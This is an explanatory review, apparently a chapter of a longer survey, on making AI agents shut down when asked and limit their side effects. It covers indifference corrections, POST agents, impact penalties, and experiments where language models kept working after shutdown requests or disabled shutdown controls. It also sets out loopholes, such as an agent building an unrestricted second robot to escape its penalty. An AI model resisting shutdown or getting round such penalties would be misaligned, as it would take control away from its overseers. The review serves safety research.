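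Stuart Armstrong had already suggested a way to do this in *Utility indifference* (2010). In his example, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the explosives before betraying anyone. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would leave the explosives alone, because disarming them adds a step that can go wrong.

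### Compensation for a change of goal

Armstrong's later formula covers any change of goal. When designers replace the goal $u$ with $v$, the agent's payoff becomes

$$v + E(u \mid u \to u) - E(v \mid u \to v)$$

The first expectation is the agent's expected score on its old goal if it kept that goal. The second is its expected score on the new goal after the change. For a shutdown, $v$ is a goal that the agent achieves by switching off.

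Suppose the agent expects 10 points if nothing changes. The table shows two possible new goals.

| Expected score on the new goal | Correction | Total after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +6 | 10 |
| 15 | −5 | 10 |

Without the correction, the agent would resist the first change and try to provoke the second. The correction makes it expect 10 points whether or not a change comes. If locking the door takes cleaning time worth 1 point, an agent that locks it gets 9 points either way, so the agent leaves the door open.

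A fixed correction would not work for long. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it more to lose from a shutdown. If the correction is too small, the agent resists, and if it is too large, the agent gains by being switched off and might do something harmful to make its programmers press the button. The correction therefore has to change with the agent's prospects, as the agent itself estimates them. If the designers calculate a correction of 6 but the agent expects 12 points from its old goal, it still expects to gain 2 by resisting.

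Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that, with the right estimates, an agent pursues its old goal optimally until its goal changes and its new goal optimally afterwards. They imagine a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns a point for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. Giving everybody a wristband earns about 0.99 points per guest, compared with 0.50 for giving them only to guests who look old enough. The indifference correction cancels the points the robot expects from selling drinks, leaving only the penalty for mistakes that human spot checks find, which averages 0.005 points for the first policy and 0.003 for the second. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and still sells drinks afterwards.

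### The corrigibility checklist

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button and test a version of Armstrong's correction against them.

| Requirement | Does indifference meet it? |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Yes |
| Have no reason to prevent the press | Only in simple cases |
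| Have no reason to cause the press | Only in simple cases |
| Build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | No |
| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Yes, but as if nobody will press the button |

The fourth requirement fails because the correction offsets the agent's loss from any damage that follows a press. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. Including a stop command would reduce its progress by 0.01 points. Without one, the machines would do 1,000 points' worth of damage if someone pressed the button. If the agent includes the command, it expects 9.99 points whether or not someone presses the button. If it leaves the command out, it expects 10 points either way, because the correction grows to cover the damage. So it leaves the command out. By the same reasoning, it would not give up 0.01 points to repair its own switch.

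It is hard to say how many resources the agent should devote to preserving its off switch. An agent that put this above everything else might waste an enormous amount on repeatedly checking the switch.

The second and third requirements fail when the agent can link the button to good or bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after a press too. The agent would therefore build the arm, and it would remove an existing arm that pressed the button after heads.

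An agent that can't reach its button could get the same effect by committing itself to do something destructive after bad luck, so that people press it. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expectation might solve this, but they find the problem of successors harder. Armstrong's original design ties the correction to a quantum measurement that decides whether the detonator works. The agent can't change the odds of the measurement, so it can't use them in this way, but it plans as if the detonator will always fail.

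An agent that plans as if it will never be switched off can cause harm by doing so. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that an agent whose reward is constant whenever some event happens behaves exactly like one that believes the event is impossible, provided it can't affect the event's probability. A robot vacuum that plans this way might pile all the furniture in the hallway to clean the floor, even if its owner nearly always switches it off before it can put the furniture back.

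How the reward is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version that gives the agent a reward equal to what it would expect to receive from the moment it reaches the button. If a route past the button is worth 8 points and a route around it is worth 10, this reward is only 8, so the agent takes the route around the button.

The agent also has little reason to keep the correction because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, deleting it would not reduce the agent's expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal. In the first example, subtracting 99% of the 4 points makes the correction 6.04 and the total after the change 10.04. This gives the agent a reason to keep the correction, but also a slight reason to provoke the change.

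Even a perfect correction needs a definition of "off". An agent in charge of a building site might endanger people by stopping every crane at once, and an orderly shutdown could take days. The evidence for the technique is also purely mathematical, and much of it comes from a model with only three steps. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) names three shutdown proposals with experimental support, and Armstrong's correction is not among them.

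### Safe interruptibility

One of the three is safe interruptibility, which Armstrong and Laurent Orseau proposed in 2016. It changes how an agent learns from interruptions and leaves its goal alone. Many agents learn a number $Q(s,a)$, the future reward they expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In Q-learning, each new experience updates this number as follows (leaving out discounting):

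$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \alpha\,Q(s_t,a_t) + (1-\alpha)\big(R_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the old estimate, and the "max" term is the value of the best next action. A related method, SARSA, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, $Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$.

Suppose cleaning the kitchen is worth 10 points and cleaning the bedroom is worth 8. On half of the robot's visits to the kitchen, its owner sends it back to its dock, which is worth 0. Q-learning still assigns 10 to entering the kitchen, because it uses the value of the best next action, cleaning, even when the owner prevents it. SARSA averages 10 and 0 to get 5, so the robot learns to avoid interruption by cleaning the bedroom instead. Updating SARSA with the action that the robot's own policy would have chosen fixes this by restoring the kitchen's value to 10.

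This method has almost no downside, but the robot needs enough uninterrupted visits to learn the value of cleaning the kitchen. It also only prevents the agent from learning from experience to avoid interruptions, but a language model can learn what a shutdown is from its training text.

### Thornley's proposal

Armstrong's correction has to keep two numbers exactly equal. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that doesn't need this balance. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent prefers four coins to two if both trajectories last ten minutes, but it has no preference between any ten-minute trajectory and any twenty-minute one, so in practice it chooses between them at random. Adding a coin to one of these two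 trajectories would make an indifferent agent prefer it, but a POST agent would still choose at random.

The motivation for POST comes from a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the theorem's setting, in which an agent can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. According to Cullen and colleagues, this and similar theorems assume that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. POST drops that assumption.

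Thorstad objects that the theorem describes agents that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may act on it. This is a fair limit on the theorem, but Thornley's proposal is meant as a failsafe for agents whose goals have gone wrong, and those agents may not care about people's wishes.

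Together with some other conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls Neutrality+, which means that the agent adds up its expected scores for each possible trajectory length and ignores how likely each length is. The next table compares this with ordinary maximisation.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score | Sum for a neutral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
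| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 14 |
| Pay 1 point to make early shutdown unlikely | 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

An ordinary agent pays and a neutral one doesn't. The rule only compares options that leave the same trajectory lengths possible.

To train such agents, designers let them repeat the same task many times without any memory of earlier rounds. The reward in round $i$ is

$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

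where $c$ is the value of the coins collected, $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of that length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $a$ is how often it has already chosen this one. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that chose the long trajectory in the first two rounds gets 0.9 for a perfect long trajectory in the third, but 1.11 for a perfect short one. Because it can't remember its choices, it does best by picking a length at random and then collecting as much as it can. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proved that the best policies for this reward do both perfectly, and tested it on simple agents in a grid world.

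Cullen and colleagues then tested neural networks in 200 unfamiliar grid worlds. The networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 out of 1 for randomness in their choice of length, depending on the training algorithm. They also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than ordinarily trained networks did, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting.

A later online account of the project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds a harder test for two small language models. Each prompt offered a way to delay shutdown that raised the expected score but lowered the score for every trajectory length, as in the table above. The models had not seen such choices in training.

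| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The training clearly carries over, but a rate of 30% would be poor for an off switch. On control prompts where delaying shutdown carried no penalty, Qwen was close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. The protection therefore depends on resistance carrying a penalty, and a more capable agent may find ways to resist that carry a smaller one. Llama overgeneralized and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for every length.

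POST doesn't guarantee that an agent's successors will accept shutdown either. The project's team replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that an agent that wanted to train a different kind of successor would face an alignment problem of its own. A neutral agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. The point about copies is weaker for an agent that can launch another company's model.

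Thorstad's main complaint is that making an agent neutral lowers its performance. In one of the grid worlds, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent gets 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. The experiments' results don't show this loss because they measure performance relative to the trajectory length the agent chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference but reply that an agent that reliably chose the longer trajectory would have the kind of preference that can lead it to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but the team has not yet tested this.

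Making an agent robustly neutral might also turn out to be as hard as giving it the right goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because the length of a trajectory is simple to observe and reward. This is plausible but untested.

### Do language models resist shutdown?

The best-known test comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they were told that running the command again would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When that instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%.

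Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment and concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish its task. The resistance vanished once the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority. A commenter disagreed with this diagnosis, arguing that the model may recognise that staying on is useful for many goals but not find this compelling enough to override an explicit order. If so, longer training on long tasks could strengthen the model's reasoning for staying on.

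A clear order should work under either explanation, so the results from the clarified prompts don't show which is right. But the theory behind Armstrong's correction applies even if a model has only a drive to finish the task and no wish to survive. Thorstad is right, however, that a maths exercise with no harm at stake is weak evidence about how models would respond to an urgent request in a catastrophe.

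Later tests use more ordinary tasks. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with a tempting shortcut, such as disabling the controls that would shut down a training run or a virtual machine. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. Blocking the legitimate way to finish raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. The 5.1% also includes shortcuts unrelated to shutdown, such as taking another team's budget.

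The largest test is *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), in which Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding work and asked seven models to continue from there, 63,000 times in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of recordings.

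The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model would read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
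| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be uncertainty about who sent the request. Fable 5 often kept working when it could not check the sender, but always stopped on these tasks when it could check. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted shutdown requests from almost anyone, so an attacker could switch it off by writing a request in a spreadsheet. Requiring a signature check would be a simple way to fix both problems.

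Doubt about whether a stop request was genuine doesn't explain every case, since 61% of the non-compliant responses in recordings of real developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models prioritized the task. When a request to stop mentioned that the token budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models kept issuing commands, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would miss them.

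These tests cover only goals given to the models in their instructions, and a model that learned misaligned goals in training might resist shutdown more. The tests also begin after the shutdown request has arrived, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would count as fully compliant. The researchers suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could try to tamper with it.

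## Penalising side effects

Disabling an off switch is one of many changes that an agent can make to the world without anyone asking for them. A robot vacuum that earns reward for dust may knock over a vase on its way to the next patch, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. Its owner could deduct points for broken vases, but the house also contains curtains, cables and a cat, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. An impact penalty charges the agent for changing things in general:

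$$\text{total score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{impact}$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how heavily a change is penalised. Armstrong's *AI safety* slides contain an early version of this penalty, which defines impact as the difference between the probable future with the AI switched on and the probable future with it left off.

Penalising side effects is meant to prevent harm that the designers didn't think of. This works if harmful changes count as large impacts, if the task itself needs only small ones, and if the designers can say what would have happened without the agent. Most of the known loopholes concern the last assumption.

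A penalty is more flexible than a ban. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that can walk round a vase to cross a room with one that must break some eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette, whereas a penalty allows it if the reward is large enough.

### Measuring a change

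Krakovna and colleagues split the design of a penalty into two choices. The first is the baseline, the state of the world that the designers compare with the actual one. The second is the deviation measure, a formula for the difference between them.

A simple measure of side effects is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In a deterministic environment, this is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps on the fastest route, or 0 if there is no route. With $\gamma = 1$, reachability is 1 for any state the agent can get to, however long it takes. The unreachability of the baseline $s'$ from the current state $s$ is $1 - R(s;s')$.

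Relative reachability looks at every possible state and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states. Suppose a kitchen robot gets 20 points for an omelette if it takes the direct route and knocks over a vase, or 19 if it goes round. The state records only whether an egg and the vase are whole or broken, so $|S| = 4$. The robot receives one penalty at the end, with $\lambda = 10$, $\gamma = 1$ and an untouched kitchen as the baseline.

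| Plan | Reward | Unreachability | Total | Relative reachability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the omelette, go round the vase | 19 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Make the omelette, break the vase | 20 | 1 | 10 | 0.75 | 12.5 |

Once the robot breaks the egg, it cannot return the kitchen to its original state. The unreachability penalty is then at its maximum, so breaking the vase as well adds nothing to it. The relative reachability penalty still increases, because the robot loses access to three of the four states instead of two, and this increase is enough to make it go around the vase.

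A test called Box checks for this flaw. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, and agents with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner under every baseline that Krakovna and colleagues tried.

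Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the designer can generate at random. (This is the same Turner who objected to the builder and breaker game.) The agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the most reward of type $i$ that it could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, its reward becomes

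$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the auxiliary goals are arranging flowers in the vase, boiling an egg and tidying the table, and that the robot could earn 4, 3 and 3 points from them. Knocking over the vase reduces the points for arranging flowers from 4 to 0 and doesn't change the others, so the fraction is 4/10. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the robot loses about 0.27 points.

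Random goals are thought to help because a broken vase or a wrecked machine interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. Five random reward functions were enough to protect the box in one of the small test worlds. Dividing by the total also makes $\lambda$ easier to choose. In most of these worlds, finishing the task ended the run and reduced every $Q_i$ to zero, so an agent with 1 point to gain never finished if $\lambda$ was above 1. Designers can start with $\lambda$ above 1 and lower it until the agent does something useful.

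### Loopholes in the baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state. But if anything else in the world moves, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause, even the movement of a clock's hands, and gains by preventing them, a behaviour researchers call interference. In the Sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to its goal. The agent can take the dish off the belt without losing time. Agents that combined this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish, because once the customer had eaten the sushi, they could no longer reach any state containing it.

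An inaction baseline compares the actual world with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in both, so the agent gains nothing by interfering, but it may now gain by undoing its own work, which is called offsetting. In the Vase test, a belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalised for as long as the real vase stays whole. If it loses 1 point per step for 15 more steps, it ends with 35 points. If it collects the reward and puts the vase back, and the vase breaks three steps later, it ends with 47.

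The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to put it back. But if the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it reaches the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the agent receives no penalty for the breakage. Designers can fix this with inaction rollouts. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it dropped the vase and then did nothing, and compares that with what would happen if it never dropped the vase.

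Rollouts also fail to prevent some delayed effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door takes time and doesn't cancel the penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

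In 2020 they therefore advised going back to the baseline of inaction from the start, although their 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise one. With that baseline, the agent does close the door. But closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both return the world to what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The baseline therefore does not distinguish between them, even though closing the door prevents damage and putting the vase back defeats the point of the task. The 2020 experiments did not include the vase on the belt.

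Inaction can also be dangerous. On a winding road, a car crashes if its driver does nothing, so the stepwise baseline does not penalise an agent driving the car for spilling coffee on the seats. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that the agent may find that the least disruptive action is to let go of the wheel.

### Which combinations pass which tests

Krakovna and colleagues tried their baselines and measures on Box, Sushi and Vase. They also tried some of them on a test in which the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal. In the table, RR stands for relative reachability and AU for attainable utility.

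| Baseline | Measure | Box | Sushi | Vase | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | RR or AU | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction from the start | Unreachability, γ = 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction from the start | RR, γ = 1, losses only | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction from the start | RR, γ = 1, all changes | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
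| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Fail | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
| Stepwise inaction | RR or AU | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not tested |

When the baseline was inaction from the start, no version of relative reachability or attainable utility clearly passed both Vase and the off-switch test. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so a measure that counts only losses (with γ = 1) doesn't penalise it, and the agent has nothing to offset. But this measure doesn't penalise disabling the off switch either, because an agent that stays on can reach more states. Counting gains as well as losses penalises disabling the switch, but it also brings back offsetting.

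AUP combines the stepwise baseline with rollouts and a measure that counts all changes. Turner and colleagues found that this version passed all five of their tests. Four closely resembled these four, and the fifth had a person walking up and down in the agent's path. Changing any of the three components made the agent fail at least one test.

Rollouts matter when an agent can disable its off switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with $\gamma = 0.996$. Disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$ points. Doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249, so without rollouts the penalty is only 1 point. A rollout compares disabling the switch with doing nothing until shutdown, which raises the penalty to roughly 250.

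Attainable utility with the starting-state baseline failed the off-switch test in Turner and colleagues' experiments but passed it in Krakovna and colleagues', so the result depends on implementation details as well as the design. Krakovna and colleagues also tuned the weight of each penalty on each test by choosing the value with the best hidden performance score, which included safety. Real designers have no such score, so a penalty that passed might still fail in practice. The failures are stronger evidence, since those penalties failed even with the best weight.

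Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derive a similar technique from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other things later. The agent earns a bonus for each future task it could still complete. To prevent interference, the bonus covers only tasks that would also be possible under the baseline. If a task would take $n$ steps from the agent's state and $n'$ steps from the baseline state, the bonus is proportional to $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. They prove that in a world without chance, an agent with no other reward can't do better than follow the baseline.

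An exact version of this technique caused no side effects or interference in four small worlds, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. When a neural network approximated the bonus, the agent averaged 1.04 side effects per run on that puzzle, compared with 3 without any bonus.

### Building a second agent

In all the tests so far, the agent acts alone. Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that a capable agent could escape the penalty by building another agent. In his example, a robot gets its reward when any robot presses a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to press a red button. Its value is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps the robot needs to reach the red button, so the penalty applies to actions that change this distance. Parts for a second robot are nearby.

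With the stepwise baseline, the escape takes three moves:

1. The first robot assembles the second where it won't block its own way. Its shortest route to the red button is the same as before, so it pays nothing.
2. It programs the second robot to stand still for two turns and then act without restrictions. If the first robot set off for the red button now, the second could not get in its way in time. Switching the second robot on is therefore free as well.
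3. From then on, the first robot does nothing. Doing nothing is the baseline, so the penalty is zero at every step, whatever the second robot does.

Rollouts don't necessarily close this loophole. The second robot's program can make it preserve the first robot's access to the red button as long as the first follows the policy the rollout assumes, and let it act freely otherwise. If the rollout assumes anything except inaction, the second robot is soon free. If it assumes inaction, the second robot is never completely free, and the penalty works much like one with inaction from the start.

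That baseline works better, but still not well. Suppose the penalty applies only to increases in power, and the first robot starts eight steps from the red button. A short corridor to the blue button passes within eight steps of the red one, so a heavy penalty makes the robot take a detour of 28 turns. A second robot can go through the corridor in 9. If building it takes five turns and $\gamma = 0.95$, the blue button is worth $0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$ with a second robot and $0.95^{28} \approx 0.24$ without one. The second robot's route avoids the penalty because the formula measures how soon the first robot could get the red button pressed, and that robot is still eight steps away.

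The trick requires the first robot to give up control. If it could shout an order as the second robot passed the red button, it could get the button pressed in one turn, and it would be penalised for that ability. The second robot also has to avoid pressing the red button. So the penalty has weakened from "don't become able to do this" to "don't do this".

Penalties for lost abilities are harder to escape. If the first robot gives its only pair of legs to an independent second robot, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalised for the loss. Armstrong concluded that, with a baseline of inaction from the start, a second agent would mostly neutralise the attainable utility penalty, which is meant to limit power, but not the relative reachability penalty, which is meant to preserve options. With the stepwise baseline, it would neutralise both.

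Designers might try to count the second agent's abilities too, but they would then need to define an agent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor could also press the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have done instead. A commenter considered dropping the comparison with inaction, but thought the agent would then gain by stopping people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from second agents.

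The general weakness is that the agent can reduce the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do. For example, a robot that made itself unable to turn while walking could take the corridor without any helper, since it could no longer turn aside to the red button.

Armstrong's argument uses diagrams and mathematics, not a trained agent, and assumes the first agent can program the second very precisely. Training might never find such a plan. Still, coding agents can now start other agents with a single command, so a penalty that covers only the agent in training would leave out much of what that agent can do.

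### SafeLife

SafeLife tests impact penalties in larger and less predictable worlds. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns stand in its way but don't affect the reward. The safety score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and 0 is perfect. Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to train an agent with a penalty specifically for green cells, because SafeLife is meant to test whether a general penalty protects them.

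One experiment used a basic penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. Some levels contained spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. The table gives results for the task of removing red cells.

| World | Weight λ | Share of task completed | Change to green cells | Change to yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | – |
| Static | 1.0 | 70% | 0.19 | – |
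| Static | 2.0 | 53% | 0.10 | – |
| With spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| With spawners | 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |

In static worlds, the penalty makes the agent somewhat safer but moderately reduces its performance. In worlds with spawners, it increases the disturbance to yellow cells tenfold, because the agent destroys new yellow patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state. This is the same loophole as in the sushi example, but it appears here in a world that nobody designed to demonstrate it. In a third kind of level, where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64.0% to 6.7% without making it any safer.

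Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used a single auxiliary reward, from a network trained to compress the agent's view into one number. They did not tell the agent which cells mattered. The table compares the AUP agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
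|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% of the ordinary agent's | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Agents trained with the basic penalty on changed cells did less damage than AUP agents on the second and third tasks, but earned less reward. When spawners were present, agents trained with the basic penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP is therefore most useful where the world changes by itself, which is the more realistic case.

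A safety technique that raises reward is unusual, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. They were also surprised that one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight. The main drawback was longer computing time, about 8 GPU-hours per run instead of 6. The penalty's weight also needed careful tuning, because agents became more cautious as its final value rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

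The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, although AUP also caused fewer side effects than ordinary training in a separate run where every level was new. Turner and colleagues did not test AUP on the exit-finding levels where the basic penalty had failed, or in worlds where the agent has only partial information. They also used AUP without rollouts, the version that had failed the off-switch test. SafeLife 1.0 has no tasks with several agents, so the experiments did not test Armstrong's loophole.

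### Language-model agents

Very few studies have trained language models with a general impact penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them. Some tools outside the model also block risky actions, such as commands that are hard to reverse.

The closest applications penalise harms that somebody has already identified. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents from different teams do one another favours that can damage the work of an absent team. In situations designed to tempt the agents, a penalty for such damage cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less.

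Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the AUP formula to agents that are already in use. A strong model proposes several actions and gives each a score $U$. Weaker models, the overseers, score the same actions, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

Here $q_i$ is overseer $i$'s score and $a_0$ is a cautious default action. The overseers' scores replace the auxiliary goals, so nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve in every possible future.

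The weight $\lambda_t$ changes as the agent works. If the designers accept violations in 10% of steps and the adjustment rate is 0.1, a step with one violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a step with none lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in ten has a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed the target if the default action is always harmless, the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and the system learns after each step whether it did harm.

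The test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical acts such as theft and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. These results are averages over ten runs of one game.

| Target rate | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
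| Always the least harmful action | 0.0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction in violations did not lower performance, but later ones lowered it substantially. The loss was greater in a test on 300 real software issues, where the most thorough of three proposed fixes contained a deliberate security flaw about half the time. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed fix in 5.0% of cases, down from 55.0% without a penalty. But it solved only 14.3% of the issues, down from 29.0%, and barely more than the 12.0% it would have solved by always choosing the most basic fix.

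In the text games, the default was the action with the fewest violations, as counted by a separate copy of the model playing the game. This loses the original advantage of impact penalties, which was that nobody had to say in advance what counts as harm. The formula also penalises any difference from the default, so an action that the overseers consider better than $a_0$ receives the same penalty as one they consider worse by the same amount. A flaw that no overseer notices may receive no penalty. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is a poor defence against extremely rare catastrophes, since the weight rises only after the harm has happened.

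## Rewarding each step for its foreseeable value

An impact penalty changes how many points an agent gets for a step, but not how training assigns credit over time. The robot vacuum gets no points at first for jamming its dust sensor. Ordinary training still reinforces the jamming, because it credits that step with every point the jammed sensor later registers.

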